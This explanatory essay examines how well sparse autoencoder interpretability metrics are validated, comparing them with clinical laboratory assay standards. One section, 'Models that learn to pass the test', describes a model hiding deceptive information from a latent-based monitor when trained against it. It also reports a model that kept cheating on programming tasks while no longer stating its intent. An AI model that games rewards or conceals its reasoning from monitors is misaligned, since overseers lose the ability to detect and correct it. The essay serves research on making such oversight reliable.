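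### What the scores measure

Researchers who propose a new design usually report how accurately it rebuilds activations when a given number of latents are active. One version of this score runs the model on the rebuilt activations and checks how well it still predicts the next token:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's prediction loss with its own activations, H* is the loss with the reconstructed ones, and H₀ is the loss with zeros in their place. If these are 2, 2.4 and 10, the score is (2.4 − 10) / (2 − 10), or 0.95. Yet a loss 0.4 higher means the model typically gives the correct token only about two thirds (e^−0.4) of the probability it gave before. Most reconstructions score well because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much.

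Karvonen and colleagues also point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could have one latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active latent, without explaining anything.

In automated labelling, a language model writes a label for a latent, and the label is scored by how well the model can use it to predict which of 14 other passages activate the latent. Ten of the 14 are random, so always answering "no" would usually be right about 71% of the time, which makes a score of 0.84 less impressive than it sounds.

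Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a known concept, such as French text. Researchers pick the latents whose average activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, train a linear probe on those latents alone, and measure its accuracy on new texts. SAEBench originally used 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. A later version, based on the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, covers 113 datasets.

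RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can change one fact without changing related ones. For example, researchers set some of the latents for Paris to their values for Tokyo. If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still writes that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of two success rates, one for the fact that should change and one for the facts that should not.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased detector, such as one that learned to recognise professors from data in which every professor was male. Researchers set the latents most associated with gender to zero and measure what fraction of the accuracy gap between the biased detector and an unbiased one this closes. If the biased detector is right 60% of the time, the unbiased one 90% and the repaired one 75%, the score is 0.5.

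For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), researchers train one detector for each of several categories, such as four professions, and set to zero the latents that matter most to one detector. If that detector's accuracy falls by 12 percentage points and the others' by an average of 2, the score is 0.10. For both SCR and TPP, they choose how many latents to remove, usually 10 but anywhere from 2 to 500.

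The remaining two scores measure absorption and how well suppressing latents makes a model forget dangerous biology.

### Repeat measurements of one dictionary

Chanin, who is one of the people behind SAEBench, audited most of these scores. He left out absorption, which diagnoses one specific fault, and forgetting, which needs a chat model. He began with precision, scoring one published dictionary for Gemma 2 2B five times and changing only the random seed of the evaluation:

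| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Noise (CV) | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated labelling | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
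| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column gives the smallest gap between two dictionaries' scores, with one run each, that is unlikely to be noise. If a single score has a standard deviation s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin uses the multiplier 2.78 from the t distribution instead of the usual 1.96. The threshold is then 2.78 × √2 × s, or 3.93s.

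Suppose two dictionaries score 0.35 and 0.40 on SCR with 500 latents removed. The threshold is 3.93 × 0.022, or 0.086, so the gap of 0.05 tells us nothing about which is better. If the researchers score each dictionary five times and compare the averages, the threshold falls to about 0.032, and the same gap would count. (Chanin's formula gives multipliers of about 2.3 for three runs and 1.5 for five. The paper prints 1.6 and 1.0, which are too lenient.)

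TPP is even noisier at its usual setting of 10 latents. The dictionary averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so another dictionary would need to score above 0.064, more than twice that average, for a single run to show that it was better.

These thresholds account only for how much a score varies when one finished dictionary is scored repeatedly, like repeated readings within a laboratory run. The thresholds also differ between dictionaries, because a score's standard deviation could be about twice as large for one dictionary as for another.

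### Scores during training and between similar dictionaries

Chanin then trained four dictionaries of two designs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at many points during training. Reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, automated labelling and RAVEL all improved with training, but SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents removed got worse for all four dictionaries. SCR also fell for both BatchTopK dictionaries at its usual setting of 10 latents.

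Chanin treats the decline as a clear sign that the scores are faulty. The decline isn't quite conclusive, because a dictionary could get better at reconstruction and worse at keeping concepts apart, for instance through absorption. To settle the question, he needed dictionaries whose true quality he could calculate.

He also tested whether the scores can separate similar dictionaries, which matters because most proposed improvements are small. He trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting, each with three seeds. For each score, he divided the variation into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and fluctuation from one point in training to the next.

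For sparse probing on five datasets with one latent, differences between dictionary variants accounted for only 5% of the variation in scores. The training seed accounted for 71% and fluctuation during training for 24%, so a ranking based on one training run per variant would mostly reflect the seed.

Differences between variants accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the 34 versions of the scores. Pure noise exceeded that share in fewer than one in a thousand simulations. Some of the seven overlap, since three are almost interchangeable measures of reconstruction and two are the 113-dataset version of probing, with one and five latents. The other two are RAVEL and the share of latents that are ever active.

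Nine of the 34 scores ranked a different variant best on each of the three seeds. If the winners were random, we'd expect about 13 scores to do this, since each would have a 38% chance. So this count alone doesn't show that the scores are bad, but it illustrates that a win on one seed is weak evidence that a variant is best.

The scores also agreed with one another only when the dictionaries were very different. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for the four dictionaries that spanned two designs, and 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants.

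### Scores against planted features

To test whether the scores measure the right thing, Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on SynthSAEBench. He made artificial versions of the tasks, such as detecting whether a planted feature was present, and compared each score with the MCC, which measures how closely the latents match the planted directions.

Sparse probing did reasonably well. With 16 latents, its rank correlation with the MCC was 0.49 for single features and 0.87 for combinations of features the dictionary should have learned. But it could not identify the best dictionaries, because its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained dictionary, while the MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

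SCR and TPP depended heavily on how many latents the researchers removed:

| Rank correlation with the MCC | 10 latents | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the dictionary | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

At 500 latents, better dictionaries tended to score worse on SCR, which supports Chanin's interpretation of the decline during training. SCR looks best at 10 latents, but even there the perfect dictionary ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The correlation between SCR and dictionary quality at 10 latents ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across three altered versions of the benchmark, each with five trained dictionaries.

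The evidence on TPP is more mixed. With 500 latents, the score got worse during training but correlated positively with the planted truth. The last row is the main problem, because a score of how well a dictionary separates its own features shouldn't track quality on features the dictionary presumably lacks.

Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP, which weakens one of the best-known results from SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka design did best on five of the eight scores, but two of those five are SCR and TPP. The remaining evidence for Matryoshka is its results on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, along with its good F1 on planted features.

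Automated labelling needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so Chanin could not test either on planted features. For labelling, human judgement is the closest thing to a reference method. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) objects that the usual score mixes the quality of the latent with the quality of the label and of the prompts used to write it. Paulo and Belrose dropped the label, showed a judge four passages that activate the latent and one that does not, and asked the judge to pick the odd one out.

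The researchers did the task themselves for 105 latents and were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. It mostly rated latents as less interpretable than the humans did, so there was little sign that it relied on patterns people cannot see. This is good evidence that a language model can stand in for a person on this task, but not that a latent people find consistent corresponds to anything the model being studied has learned.

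### Random dictionaries and random models

Another check is to run blanks. Chanin made two spoiled versions of a published Gemma dictionary. In one, he shuffled the latents' decoder directions, so each latent responded to the same texts but pointed in the wrong direction. In the other, he replaced the weights with random ones and adjusted the cut-off to keep about the same number of latents active.

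| Score | Original | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated labelling | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The shuffling did not change the sparse probing or automated labelling scores at all, because both use only the encoder. That may be fine for a team that flags transcripts, since it never uses the directions. But a researcher who adds a latent's direction to a model's activations would get the wrong effect from a dictionary with excellent scores.

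The random dictionary's scores are also a more realistic baseline than zero. A sparse probing score of 0.80 is only about halfway between the random dictionary's score and the original's. The random dictionary's labelling score is close to the 71% that a judge would get by always answering "no".

All the scores fell for the fully random dictionary, so they can detect complete failure. Partly random dictionaries are a harder test. Besides the version whose directions had to stay near their starting points, Korznikov and colleagues trained one with fixed random directions, which still learns when to activate its latents, and one with a fixed random encoder, which learns only the cut-offs and the directions.

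On sparse probing with one latent, a BatchTopK dictionary with fixed directions scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary one, and the version with a fixed encoder scored 0.65. These results suggest that size alone can inflate this score, as it did for the untrained image dictionaries.

The RAVEL results were less dramatic than the paper's summary implies. Ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries scored 0.72–0.74. The versions with a fixed encoder or fixed directions scored about 0.6, far above Chanin's random dictionary but clearly below the ordinary ones. Only the version that could adjust its directions matched the ordinary dictionary, and it reached 0.78 at the least sparse setting.

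That version's gap on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) is also smaller than Chanin's threshold of 0.035 for a single run. So the scores cannot distinguish a fully trained dictionary from one whose directions stay within 37 degrees of random, though this does not mean the two are equally good. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on dictionaries. They suggest requiring new designs to beat these baselines by a wide margin.

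Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the model instead of the dictionary, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another they randomized everything except the embeddings, the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers. They also used the models before any training, and a control in which each token got a new random embedding every time it occurred.

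"Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" compares dictionaries trained on trained and random versions of language models, and on a control. The study labelled 100 latents from each dictionary and tested the labels. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the label scores for random models were close to those for trained ones, and only the control scored near chance. Reconstruction scores showed a broadly similar pattern.

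A dictionary trained on a random network can get good labels because the network still carries information about its input. As long as "dog" is always represented by the same list of numbers, the random layers turn it into a consistent pattern, and a latent can learn to respond to that pattern. The label "the word dog" is then accurate, although the network has learned nothing about dogs. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a dictionary might correctly describe this very simple computation.

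They did find a measure that separated trained models from random ones, the entropy of each latent's activity across different tokens. A latent that responds only to "dog" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different words has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, where latents respond to more abstract things. In random models it tended to stay lower and did not rise in the same way.

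However, an earlier Anthropic study found that labelling scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and work on chess models found that dictionaries extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Their results come from one family of models and one type of text.

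How much this matters depends on the use. A latent that would also appear in a random network may work well for sorting transcripts by topic. But a high labelling score is not enough to support a claim that the latent reveals how the model reasons, and a random model's score is an obvious control to report beside it.

### Dictionaries against simpler methods

Laboratories compare a new assay with an existing one on the same patients' samples, and researchers can likewise compare dictionaries with existing methods on the same task. Google DeepMind did this for detecting harmful intent, and a linear probe beat every detector built on latents.

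Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes across 113 datasets. According to Chanin's summary, plain logistic regression outperformed dictionaries when labelled data were scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. Like DeepMind's test, this result counts against the hope that a few meaningful latents would generalize better than a probe.

Dictionaries scored higher on some datasets, but a few higher scores are weak evidence. Suppose two methods are equally good and each one's measured accuracy varies by 1 percentage point by chance. Choosing whichever did better on each dataset would appear to gain about 0.56 points on average, although having both methods adds nothing. Researchers can avoid this false gain by choosing the method on one set of data and scoring it on another.

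*AxBench*, published by Wu and colleagues in 2025, compares dictionaries with other ways of steering a model's text towards a concept. Jedryszek and Crook steered by adding a latent's direction to the activations. Researchers can instead ask for the concept in the prompt, or use the difference in means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. If those averages are (2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), the steering direction is (1.5, −0.5). According to Chanin, Wu and colleagues found dictionaries inferior to both alternatives.

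Karvonen and colleagues also trained a supervised method directly on the RAVEL task, and it scored 0.87. Ordinary dictionaries scored about 0.73 and a random one scored 0.29, so ordinary dictionaries were roughly three quarters of the way from random to supervised. The supervised method had more training and more adjustable parts, so its score is more of a ceiling than a fair comparison.

Dictionaries do better on some comparisons. In sparse probing, all of Karvonen and colleagues' dictionaries scored much higher than probes using the same number of individual entries in the model's activations, which scored 0.65. A latent is therefore a better unit for recognising a concept than a single activation entry, even if a probe that uses every entry is better still.

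These tasks all use concepts that people had already named and labelled, which favours methods that learn from labels. A dictionary can also suggest concepts that nobody had thought of, as when a latent for question marks exposed a flaw in DeepMind's own data. But the fair comparison for this use is with other ways of searching. In AuditBench, where the aim was to find an unknown planted behaviour, the best tool did not use the model's internals.

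### Does a better score lead to a better result?

Researchers could test proxy scores the way statisticians test surrogate endpoints across trials. Each change to a dictionary's design or size corresponds to a treatment, the proxy score to the surrogate, and performance on a real task to the outcome.

SAEBench comes closest to such a comparison. Every newer design scored better than the older ReLU design on reconstruction, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. So across that large step, reconstruction and most other scores improved together.

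This link does not hold among the newer designs. With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed best, while Matryoshka ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction but led on most of the other scores. P-annealing ranked sixth on reconstruction but consistently beat the fourth-ranked Gated design on absorption. Reconstruction seems to work like a surrogate endpoint that separates an old drug from a new class of drugs but can't rank the drugs within that class.

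The results for dictionary size were more like those for torcetrapib. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction and automated labelling generally improved, but absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. A researcher who chose the largest dictionary for its reconstruction and labelling scores could get a "deception" latent that misses more cases of deception than one from a smaller dictionary.

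Most of SAEBench's outcomes are themselves proxies, which limits what it can establish. Accuracy on sparse probing or RAVEL is closer to something a user wants than reconstruction is, but neither measures whether a safety team catches more harmful transcripts. Results on real tasks come from isolated changes, such as DeepMind's fine-tuning of its dictionaries on chat data. One change that helped is not enough to tell whether improvements in a score generally predict improvements in the task.

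A proper test would take perhaps ten designs, record each one's proxy scores, and measure all of them on a task such as detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar prompts. Noise in the proxy scores could hide a real relationship. Suppose the designs' true scores on five-dataset sparse probing have a standard deviation of 0.01 and a true correlation of 0.9 with the task. Measurement noise of 0.009 would reduce the observable correlation to about 0.67. With ten designs, chance alone can produce correlations up to about 0.63, so even this strong relationship would be barely detectable. The 113-dataset version has noise of only about 0.001, so the correlation would stay close to 0.9.

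Differences between training seeds would weaken it again, so each design would need several dictionaries. This is feasible, since Chanin's dictionaries, each trained on 1.5 billion tokens, took about 12 hours each on one high-end GPU. Ten designs with three seeds each would take about 360 hours, or 15 days.

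## Where does the comparison with clinical chemistry break down?

A manufacturer validates a cholesterol test once, and hospitals then use it on millions of samples. Interpretability researchers instead train a new dictionary for every model, using the activations the dictionary will measure, and rely on someone to interpret its latents. A company can also train a model in ways that change the dictionary's readings, but it cannot change the chemistry of cholesterol.

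### A new instrument for every model

A dictionary's validation seems to expire each time a company releases a new model. *Case Study*, from Mechanistic Validity, a website on how to judge claims about neural networks, describes latents as model-specific by construction because each dictionary learns from one model's activations.

How much this matters depends on what counts as a sample. If a safety team uses latents to flag transcripts, each transcript is a sample, and the team can use one dictionary on millions of them before the company replaces the model. If a company wants to show that a model has no hidden objective, the model itself is the only sample.

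Drug companies also use short-lived assays. Every new drug needs its own, which a laboratory validates, uses for some trials and then retires, but ICH's rules for validating them stay the same. Researchers could likewise validate a recipe for building dictionaries. Suppose a recipe's deception detector caught an average of 90% of planted cases in ten earlier models, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The usual formula gives a 95% range for the eleventh model:

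90 ± 2.26 × 3 × √(1 + 1/10), or about 83% to 97%

This assumes that the eleventh model resembles the other ten. Companies build new models to do things the old ones couldn't, so a team would still need to run some planted cases on each release.

### Built from the thing it measures

Mechanistic Validity raises a deeper objection, which it summarises as "The instrument creates the object". A thermometer exists before anyone puts it in the water, but latents come from training on the same activations that people then use them to describe.

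Manufacturers often make antibodies for a blood test by injecting an animal with the protein they want to detect, so they know what the antibodies are meant to bind. A learned dictionary is trained without anyone specifying which features it should contain, and training will produce features from almost any network, including one with random weights.

The best protection against a misleading score is to compare it with a blank, such as random directions or an untrained network. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Theory* illustrates this with a score for how often swapping internal states between prompts changes the output as an explanation predicts. In the example, the score is 0.48, but random directions score 0.38 and the untrained network scores 0.33, so the finding is a gain of 0.10 over random directions and 0.15 over the untrained network. The same page cites a 2025 proof by Sutter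 and colleagues that even random networks score almost perfectly if the method for matching a network to an explanation is flexible enough.

### Somebody has to label the output

A cholesterol test returns a number in agreed units, but a latent's number means little until a person or a language model labels it. Pathologists who grade stained tumour samples by eye are also part of the measurement, and laboratories check how well they agree. Barez and colleagues recommend doing this for interpretability with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa:

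κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two people judge whether each of 100 latents concerns deception. Both say yes to 10 and no to 80, and they disagree on the other 10, with each saying yes to five of them. They agree on 90%, but because each says yes 15% of the time, they would agree on 74.5% by chance. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

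Agreement between labellers doesn't make the label right. A pathologist chooses a grade from a fixed scale, while a labeller invents the category after reading the passages that activate the latent most. Mechanistic Validity calls it circular to test the label on those same passages. A latent labelled "deception" might instead respond to formal language with negations, or to long sentences, and testing the latent on sarcasm and fiction could expose this.

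The choice of comparison text can decide the result. Signal detection theory measures how well a detector separates two groups:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and d′ is the difference between the z values of two shares. If the latent is active on 45 of 50 deceptive passages and 1 of 50 ordinary web pages, d′ is 1.28 + 2.05, or about 3.3. If the web pages are replaced with 50 passages of sarcasm and fiction, and the latent is active on 30 of them, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.0. Mechanistic Validity classifies values above 2 as strong and those above 1 as moderate. A laboratory would call the second comparison an interference test. A team can run one for each of the 20 latents it relies on, but probably not for a million.

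### Models that learn to pass the test

Suppose a developer thinks a "deception" latent is active too often and adds its activation to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = task loss + μ × latent's activation

The weight μ sets how strongly training pushes the reading down. Training can lower the reading by making the model less deceptive, or by moving the same information to a direction the latent doesn't read.

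The three-topic dictionary shows how the latent can stop working. Suppose the model has a third neuron and represents one unit of money as (−0.5, 0.87, 0), which the money latent reads as 1. If training moves money to the third neuron, the activation becomes (0, 0, 1) and the latent reads 0. The model still handles money exactly as before once its later layers learn to use the third neuron.

OpenAI researchers saw something similar in 2025 when they penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention. This is only indirect evidence about dictionaries, because the monitor in that experiment read the model's text rather than its activations.

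A company can also make the readings unreliable by accident. If it keeps adjusting its training until a version of the model passes the dictionary check, it may select a model for which the dictionary gives wrong readings.

Medical tests have also failed because the thing they detect changed. In 2006, researchers in Sweden discovered a strain of chlamydia without the piece of DNA that two widely used tests looked for. Infected people tested negative, went untreated and passed the strain on. The tests had been accurate when manufacturers validated them, and the remedy was to test for other parts of the DNA. But the bacteria depended on chance mutations, while training against an interpretability tool adjusts a model's weights directly to lower the tool's reading.

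A team could train a new dictionary on the altered model, which in the toy case would find money on the third neuron. It could also withhold one dictionary's readings from the people who train the model. Either way, error rates measured beforehand apply only if nobody has since trained the model against the readings, so a statement of intended use should include that condition.

### Who checks the laboratory?

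Other organizations help judge the accuracy of clinical laboratories. Reference laboratories run the slow, accurate methods that serve as the standard for everyone else's results. Accreditation bodies send inspectors to check procedures, records and staff training. Outside bodies also run proficiency tests, which in the US generally involve five samples three times a year for each regulated substance. At least four of the five results must fall within the limit. A laboratory that fails two rounds out of three can lose permission to run the test.

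Proficiency testing works because it is repeated continually. A single round reliably catches only large errors. For example, a cholesterol method with a bias of 8% and a CV of 3% has a total error of about 13%, well above the 10% limit. But only a quarter of its readings fall outside the limit, so it would pass a round about 63% of the time.

An equivalent for interpretability would send several companies the same set of models, some with a hidden behaviour and some without, and publish how many each company identified correctly. AuditBench provides models with planted behaviours, but none without them. The harder problem is that companies build their best dictionaries for their own unreleased models. Tests on a shared open model would assess their procedures and staff, but the results might not carry over to the unreleased models, which is the commutability problem. Planting behaviours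 in a copy of the company's own model would avoid this, but an outside body would need access to that model.

National metrology institutes, which maintain each country's measurement standards, could supply part of the system. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), argues that such institutes can help because they are independent of the companies they would test. It proposes that they work out how to state the uncertainty of an AI system's output, provide standard datasets, and trace data and algorithms through a system's life, the way they trace a measurement back to a primary standard. NPL also wants to offer on-demand checks of specific aspects of AI systems, starting with examples from medicine and manufacturing.

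NPL is promoting its own services, but it acknowledges that measurement institutes work slowly because they put rigour first, that they have far less money than technology companies, and that others should probably do the routine checks that algorithms meet a standard. Clinical chemistry divides the work similarly, since an institute certifies pure cholesterol but does not inspect hospitals. NPL's example projects mostly use AI as the instrument, for instance to read heart recordings or mammograms, so reference models for dictionaries would be something new.

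### Standards from other fields

Psychologists have long had to validate measurements of things they cannot isolate as a physical substance, such as anxiety. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed construct validity, under which people judge a test by whether its scores behave as a theory of the concept predicts. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added that different methods of measuring the same trait should agree, and that measurements of different traits should not.

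Suppose a team scores 200 transcripts for deception and sarcasm, using both dictionary latents and probes. The deception latent's scores correlate at 0.5 with the deception probe's but at 0.7 with the sarcasm latent's. By Campbell and Fiske's rule, the deception latent fails, because its readings depend more on the method than on the concept. This check needs no reference material, so it suits dictionaries better than much of what clinical chemistry uses.

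Mechanistic Validity builds on this tradition. The site's main pages name no author, and its taxonomy was last updated on 16 May 2026. It divides about 27 criteria into five types of validity:

- Construct validity concerns whether the claimed thing is a coherent concept.
- Measurement validity concerns whether the instrument is trustworthy.
- Internal validity concerns whether the component really causes the behaviour.
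- External validity concerns whether the result holds beyond the test conditions.
- Interpretive validity concerns whether the description goes further than the evidence.

Its measurement criteria are close to a laboratory's. Reliability is the share of variation in the readings that comes from real differences:

reliability = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²)

Here σ_T² is the true variance and σ_E² is the error variance. The site cites conventions that 0.7 is acceptable and that small differences require 0.9. The 1976 Aspen goal allowed a method's variance to be a quarter of the natural variance, which gives 1 / 1.25, or 0.8, so the two fields had settled on similar limits despite having little contact.

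Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sorts claims into five tiers based on their evidence, from "Proposed" to "Validated (within scope)". The weakest type of evidence sets the tier, so a claim with unreliable measurement stays at "Proposed" even if its other evidence is strong. Dictionary latents as a class are rated between "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive", the two lowest tiers.

The Mechanistic Validity site is a useful checklist, but not a settled standard. *The Five Validity Types* says that no published paper has reached the top tier, while *Case Studies* places a circuit for modular addition there. The two pages that list the tiers also order the middle ones differently. Latents have been compared with probes for first letters and harmful intent, contrary to the claim that nobody has compared them with directions found by other methods.

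*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* uses three criteria and rates whole families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention maps | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

"Reproducible" can mean that repeated runs agree or that an interpretation still holds on unfamiliar inputs, and a laboratory keeps these two properties separate. In the paper's example, a translation model has a neuron that is active for male doctors. If every doctor in the training text is male, the neuron could represent either the profession or the gender. Repeating the measurement on similar text would not show which, but testing the neuron on text about a female doctor would.

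Barez and colleagues give formulas for their five criteria. Necessity, for example, is the share of a behaviour that disappears when researchers disable a component. If removing a latent cuts refusals from 80% to 30%, its necessity is 1 − 30/80, or about 0.63. Users first specify the model, layers, behaviour and success criteria. This is close to a context of use, but it omits the decision that will depend on the result. Barez and colleagues admit that their thresholds may be arbitrary and that scoring all five criteria may require too many resources for large studies.

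The standards would often agree, but not always. The next table applies each scheme's rules to three cases. None of its entries is a published verdict.

| Case | Fit for purpose | Mechanistic Validity | Three criteria | Five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed latents flag transcripts with known error rates, but new seeds rarely reproduce them | Accept | Stays at "Proposed" | Fails on reproducibility | Low score for stability |
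| Researchers fully explain a toy network that does modular addition | No verdict without a use | "Validated (within scope)" | Probably passes all | High scores |
| A search for a hidden objective finds nothing, and nobody knows the detection rate | Reject | No mechanism to rate | Fails on falsifiability | No score for causal validity |

The disagreement in the first row arises partly because Mechanistic Validity judges claims that a component carries out a certain computation. The safety team makes no such claim and only needs the flags to be right often enough. The third row shows a more serious problem. Barez and colleagues' tests of causal validity, such as necessity, measure effects on a known behaviour, but a search for a hidden objective starts without one. Their stability scores would still apply, but agreement between seeds does not show how often the search misses an objective.

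Some proposals are narrower and could be added to any of these schemes. *Position* recommends that papers state whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what changes if an assumption fails. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares a circuit with random components of the same kinds, and requires evidence that the experiment could have detected a difference. Without that evidence, finding that a circuit does no better than random might mean that the behaviour is spread across the network or that the measurement is too crude. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats an intervention experiment as a sample from a larger set of prompts and interventions, so researchers can attach a statistical guarantee to the average score.

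In *Evaluating explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge explanations by virtues drawn from four schools in the philosophy of science. These virtues may help researchers choose between explanations, but a safety team would still need to know how often its chosen explanation will be wrong.

### Would a standard do more harm than good?

A formal standard could make weak tools look trustworthy. Lan and colleagues give an example in which an automated audit checks a circuit explanation against a list of guidelines. A toy circuit for completing a sentence with the right name satisfied most of them, but failed the checks on whether different starting points or tie-breaks would produce the same circuit. A reader who counted the passes might miss that the circuit could be one of several equally good ones. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rejects a single overall score because two circuits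 with the same score can have different weaknesses.

One weakness of fit-for-purpose validation here is that the people who want to use the tool also define its purpose. A team could validate a latent for flagging transcripts, and a release report could later cite it as evidence that the model rarely deceives, even though nobody had measured how many cases it misses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns of a similar shift in science, when people take a mechanism found in a model as evidence about the outside world. It recommends using such findings to generate hypotheses that experts then test independently.

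The opposite worry is that a standard would block useful tools. The forum post *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* shows how strict one could become. It calls for guarantees that hold for every input in a defined range, such as a proof that part of a network can never activate a forbidden feature, and rules out statistical evidence from samples. A detector that caught 99% of harmful requests would fail that standard, as would every medical test.

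Even a moderate standard could do harm if it applied to every use. When the question-mark latent exposed a flaw in Google DeepMind's harmful-intent data, nobody needed to know the latent's error rate, because the team could confirm the flaw by reading the prompts. Requiring the dictionary to be consistent across seeds first would have delayed a finding that anyone could check in minutes. The FDA's slow biomarker qualification suggests such delays could be long.

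The second worry is therefore mainly an objection to uniform standards. A standard tied to use would require almost no validation for a dictionary that only suggests where to look. The worry about false authority is harder to answer, because it concerns what people do with a result after validation. A published statement of use helps only if somebody outside the company can point out when a claim goes beyond it. Clinical laboratories have inspectors and proficiency tests for that, but interpretability has no such body, so a company that adopted the standard today would have to judge its own compliance.
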